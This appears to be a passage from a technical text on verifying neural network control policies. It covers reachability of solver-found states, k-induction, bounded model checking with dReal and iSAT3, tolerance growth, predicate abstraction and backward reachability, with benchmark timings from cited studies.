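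## Can the policy ever reach the states found?

Each query covers a single decision, so the solver finds a state in which the policy takes the specified action without checking whether the system could ever reach that state. Serrano and Warren call such states "on policy", because the policy would take the action there, but warn that they may not be "on trajectory", because running the policy may never lead to them. Checking this requires a model of how the system moves, and current methods often cover only a few steps.

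### Unreachable states in Lunar Lander

The Lunar Lander query restricts only the horizontal position and the action. A solver could therefore return a state where the craft is at x = 0.5, upside down, with both leg-contact flags set to 1. No game produces this state, because an upside-down craft's legs can't touch the ground.

Other states are physically possible, but the trained policy never enters them. Every game starts with the craft near the top centre of the screen. Suppose the solver returns a state where the craft is upright at x = 0.9 and drifting right, and the policy fires an engine that pushes it further right. An untrained policy could easily end up in that state, but one that steers towards the pad from the start would not, so this mistake would never lower its score. Serrano and Warren suspected that the unsat answers their agents lost late in training concerned states like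 this.

### Does an unreachable state matter?

One view is that a fault in a state that never occurs doesn't matter, because the action the policy would take there affects neither reward nor safety. Fixing the fault wastes effort, and counting it makes the policy look worse than it is. Training on such states can also bias the policy in states that do occur.

The opposite view is that states that never occur in normal operation may still occur when something goes wrong. A gust of wind could push the craft to x = 0.9, where the policy would make things worse. A faulty sensor can even report an impossible state, and the policy will act on it because it receives only the sensor readings, not the craft's true position. If both contact sensors jam at 1 during flight, the policy still has to choose an action. An adversary who can alter the inputs could pick the most harmful state.

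Which view is right depends on the system. In a simulation without wind or sensor faults, the first view is mostly right once training has finished. During training, the next version of the policy may enter a state that the current version never does. For a real aircraft, the second view is safer. Engineers can make the dispute easier to settle by listing the disturbances and faults the system should tolerate, then checking whether the state is reachable under those conditions.

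Only the states that a solver returns need to be checked for reachability. An unsat answer means that no state in the region leads to the bad action, so no reachable state there does either.

### Limiting the query to plausible states

The simplest check is to record the states from a few thousand games and see whether any is close to the one the solver found. A close match suggests that the fault matters in practice. If there is no close match, that is only weak evidence that the policy can't reach the state, since it may do so rarely.

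Extra constraints can stop the solver from returning impossible states. For the upside-down craft, the query could include

left flag = 0 or right flag = 0 or |tilt| ≤ π/2,

so that both legs can touch the ground only if the craft is at most 90 degrees from upright. dReal accepts such conditions directly. The risk is that a constraint excludes states that do occur, because an unsat answer then no longer covers them. A box drawn around recorded states carries this risk, since the next game may leave the box.

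Ruling this out requires proving that the constraint is an invariant, meaning it holds in every state the system can reach. The usual proof is by induction. The constraint must hold in every starting state, and one step from any state that satisfies it must lead to another state that does. A solver can check the second condition with one copy of the policy and one of the equations of motion.

A true invariant can fail this test, because some unreachable state may satisfy it and still lead to a violation. A stronger method, k-induction, can prove some of these invariants. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* presents it as two queries. The first checks that the property holds for the first k states of every run. The second assumes that it holds for k states in a row and checks that it holds for the next one. If the solver proves both, the property holds for runs of any length. In *Towards Scalable Verification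 of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) combine k-induction with a partly automated search for invariants in their tool whiRL 2.0. They report that, for policies that control communication networks, it proved properties that earlier methods could not prove.

### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking puts a whole sequence of decisions into one formula. Let π be the policy and f the function that gives the next state from the current state and action. For k steps the formula is

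Start(s₀) and s₁ = f(s₀, π(s₀)) and … and sₖ = f(sₖ₋₁, π(sₖ₋₁)) and Bad(sₖ).

An exact solution is a complete path from a starting state to a bad one. If the solver returns unsat for every length up to k, the policy cannot reach a bad state within k steps, although it might on the next step.

The formula contains a copy of the network for every step. For Serrano and Warren's Lunar Lander policy, 100 steps would need 6,400 tanh equations plus the equations of motion, and a landing usually takes more than 100 steps. Someone also has to write f, which in flight needs little more than gravity, engine thrust, and the sine and cosine of the tilt. Contact with the ground is much harder to describe, because a physics engine computes it on randomly generated terrain.

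The method works for any network the chosen solver accepts, so with dReal it could handle tanh policies. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) translates the problem for ReLU policies into linear constraints with some integer variables. In one example, a pendulum, this requires replacing the sine in the equations of motion with a piecewise-linear approximation, whereas dReal would accept the sine directly.

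### The cart-pole study with iSAT3

In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues tried bounded model checking on a cart that has to balance a pole. A sigmoid network with two hidden layers reads the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, then outputs the force on the cart. Their solver, iSAT3, prunes and splits boxes much as dReal does, and it accepts exponentials and cosines. If it cannot settle a query, it returns a box called a candidate solution. Each constraint has a solution somewhere in the box, but the box may not contain a point that satisfies all of them.

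The simulator computes each 20-millisecond step of the model in ten smaller steps with a Runge-Kutta method, a standard way to approximate solutions to equations of motion. iSAT3 has no loops, so Scheibler and colleagues wrote out all ten smaller steps, which produced more than 400 constraints.

They tested two properties. The simple one concerns which states the system can reach from a given range of starting states, so the solver mostly calculates forwards. The complex one concerns whether the system can reach a particular set of states, so the solver must also make many deductions from outputs back to inputs. The limits were 900 seconds and 8,000 megabytes of memory. In the table, "plain" is the direct translation and "extended" is a version of iSAT3 they modified for this problem.

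| Steps | Simple, plain | Simple, extended | Complex, plain | Complex, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 s | 0.3 s | 6.1 s | 0.4 s |
| 2 | 95 s | 0.4 s | 78 s | 0.5 s |
| 3 | 660 s | 0.4 s | timeout | 1.0 s |
| 10 | out of memory | 0.7 s | timeout | 1.7 s |
| 500 | out of memory | 75 s | not reported | not reported |

The plain version failed partly because iSAT3 breaks every formula into tiny constraints joined by extra variables. To avoid endless loops, it ignores very small improvements to a variable's bounds, and the ignored improvements add up over hundreds of constraints. It also updates variables in an inefficient order, often recalculating the same one several times. The extended version has five built-in functions that compute bounds on the next state and the network's action directly, which removes the extra variables.

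The intervals also widen from step to step. Scheibler and colleagues used numbers with up to 1,024 bits of precision to get useful results at 500 steps. More precision reduces rounding errors but not the overestimates of interval arithmetic.

The 500 steps cover ten seconds of motion, but only for the simple property. Checking whether a policy can reach a state a solver has found is closer to the complex property, for which the longest reported run covers 0.2 seconds. Scheibler and colleagues conclude that their method handles only short runs and very basic safety properties.

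### How the tolerance grows over several steps

dReal has a companion tool, dReach, that performs this unrolling for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. As *Formal Feature Interpretation of Hybrid Systems* (2017) explains, a δ-sat answer from dReach means that the system can reach the goal if one allows errors of up to δ in the goal and in the formulas that describe the system. An unsat answer has no such qualification. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes this as allowing bounded errors "on the safe side", because the tolerance can cause a false alarm but cannot hide a real danger.

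The false alarms can become large, because dReal may relax the equation for every step. Suppose the state is a single number and each step has the form sᵢ₊₁ = g(sᵢ), where g combines the policy and the motion. After relaxation, sᵢ₊₁ may differ from g(sᵢ) by up to δ. Let L be the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. If eᵢ is the gap between the solver's path and the true path from the same starting state, then

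eᵢ₊₁ ≤ L eᵢ + δ, and so eₖ ≤ δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

For δ = 0.001, the largest possible gap is:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 138 |

If the policy draws nearby states together at every step, the gap never exceeds 0.01. But if each step can push them 10% further apart, the tolerance gives almost no useful bound on the gap after 50 steps in a system whose variables range from −1 to 1. A formula with a separate variable for each neuron is worse, because the error added at each step is a multiple of δ that depends on the weights.

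When a policy has discrete actions and two are almost tied, the relaxed formula lets the solver choose the one with the slightly lower score. The next state can then be wrong by the full effect of firing an engine instead of leaving it off, however small δ is. The bound above therefore applies only to policies whose output changes smoothly, or to paths that stay away from ties.

One can easily test for a false alarm by running the real policy in the simulator for k steps from the solver's starting state and checking whether it reaches a bad state. If the run stays safe, a smaller δ or a search nearby may help, as with a single decision.

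A path that fails this test can still be a sign of the poor robustness that Gao and colleagues warn about. If each step is one equation, the system could follow the solver's path under disturbances of at most δ per step, which may matter to someone worried about gusts of wind. However, δ is usually far smaller than a realistic gust, so it is better to write the disturbance into the formula as a variable with its own range.

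### Predicate abstraction

Predicate abstraction groups states and checks which groups the policy can move between, instead of following exact states for a fixed number of steps. A predicate is a yes-or-no condition such as x ≥ 7, and all states that satisfy the same predicates form one group, called an abstract state.

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, apply this to policies. For two abstract states A and B and an action a, they use a solver to check whether A contains a state where the policy picks a and that action leads into B. If it does, they draw an arrow from A to B. If no chain of arrows leads from the starting states to an unsafe one, the policy is safe for runs of any length. Finding such a chain does not prove the policy unsafe, because the chain may be spurious, meaning that no real run follows it.

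The policy can cause this. Suppose an agent stands on a row of squares numbered 0 to 8 and can either step left or jump into a pit. It starts on square 2, and its policy jumps only on square 7. If all nine squares form one abstract state, the solver finds that the policy jumps somewhere in that state, so the abstraction gets an arrow to the pit. But the agent never reaches square 7, because the policy steps left from square 2, even though the agent could jump from there.

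*Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes how to remove such a path. The program compares the state the agent actually reaches, square 2, with the solver's example, square 7, and adds a predicate that separates them, here x ≥ 7. Squares 0 to 6 now form their own abstract state, and the policy never jumps or moves right from any of them, which proves it safe. Ordinary predicate abstraction also produces spurious paths when the states the system reaches in A are not the ones from which the action leads to B. Adding predicates can remove these too.

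With several variables, the original method adds a predicate for every variable whose value differs between the two states. The 2023 paper instead uses a solver to find which variables affect the policy's choice and splits only on those. This sometimes made the search faster, but no version was consistently best.

The method works in principle with any activation function, but the implementation supports only ReLU networks and integer state variables. The tested policies had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons and played small planning games. People supplied the predicates for the 2022 tests, in which the method proved all starting states safe in a block-stacking game and 4,839 of 4,900 abstract starting states safe in a sliding-tile puzzle. On a racetrack game, it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state from every other.

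Vinzent and colleagues also ran bounded model checking on these games, with a 12-hour limit. For the smallest policy, it found a three-step path to a crash on the racetrack in 37 seconds. For policies with 64 neurons per layer, it never got beyond seven steps on the racetrack or four steps in the other games. Bounded model checking is therefore a reasonable way to look for short failures, but it proved little about policies without them.

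A proof of safety can also be misleading if the policy is safe only because it stops acting. In some of these games, the policy could choose a move that the rules forbid, which ended the run. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, restricted the choice to legal moves and checked the same policies again. One policy for the sliding-tile puzzle, with 32 neurons per layer, had passed as safe without this restriction but was unsafe with it.

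For a tanh policy, dReal could in principle decide which arrows to draw, though nobody appears to have tested this. A false positive would add an arrow that shouldn't exist, which might prevent a proof but could not make one wrong.

### Backward reachability

Backward reachability starts from the bad states and works out which states could have come before them, one step at a time. If none of the resulting sets includes a starting state, the policy cannot reach the bad states within the number of steps computed. The method suits a single state returned by a solver, because a small box around that state can serve as the target.

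With disturbances, the states that may lead to a bad state differ from those that must. Suppose the policy moves a craft right by 0.1 per step, wind changes this by up to 0.02 either way, and the bad states are those with x ≥ 1. From x ≥ 0.88, the craft may reach them on the next step if the wind pushes it far enough right. From x ≥ 0.92, it must reach them whatever the wind does. A safety proof has to use the first set and can safely overestimate it. A proof that the craft always reaches a goal needs the second kind of set, computed for the goal, and must not overestimate it.

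In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute both kinds of set for ReLU policies in systems with non-linear motion. To find the states that may lead to the target, they enclose the motion in linear pieces and encode the network exactly. An optimiser then finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable among these states. These values form a box, and repeating the calculation inside that box gives a smaller one.

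Calculating one box per step adds an overestimate each time, so several steps can also be solved together. The boxes were about 40 times smaller than those of an earlier method on a car model with four state variables, and over 2,900 times smaller on a model of an aircraft's orientation with six state variables. For the medium-sized car policy, the calculation took 125 seconds instead of 4,981.

FABRIC combines this with the more common forward analysis, which overestimates where the system can go from its starting states. For the car, it calculates 47 steps forwards from the start and three steps backwards from the unsafe states. The policy is safe if the forward sets never touch the unsafe states and the last forward set does not overlap any backward set. The table gives times in seconds for the medium-sized policies. TORA is a model of a cart with an actuator.

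| System | State variables | Total steps | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, avoids unsafe states | FABRIC, reaches goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 20 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| Car | 4 | 50 | 1,158 | 260 | 261 |
| Aircraft | 6 | 10 | 5,823 | 3,459 | 7,350 |

FABRIC helped most on the car, where it proved both properties in less than half the time forward analysis took. On TORA, forward analysis was so fast that the backward steps only added work. On the aircraft, FABRIC was faster than forward analysis at proving safety alone, but took almost twice as long to prove both properties. Akinwande and colleagues chose the number of forward and backward steps by hand and leave automating the choice to future work.

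The largest policies had three hidden layers of 200 neurons for TORA, one layer of 1,000 for the car and three layers of 128 for the aircraft. All are larger than the Lunar Lander policy, but they use ReLU and output continuous controls, so a tanh policy that picks one of four discrete actions would need a different encoding. The tests also provide little evidence about gusts or faults. The method allows for disturbances, but the car's were at most 0.0001, in a single variable, and the aircraft had none. Larger disturbances would enlarge the backward sets, and a state that the policy provably cannot reach in calm conditions may then become reachable.
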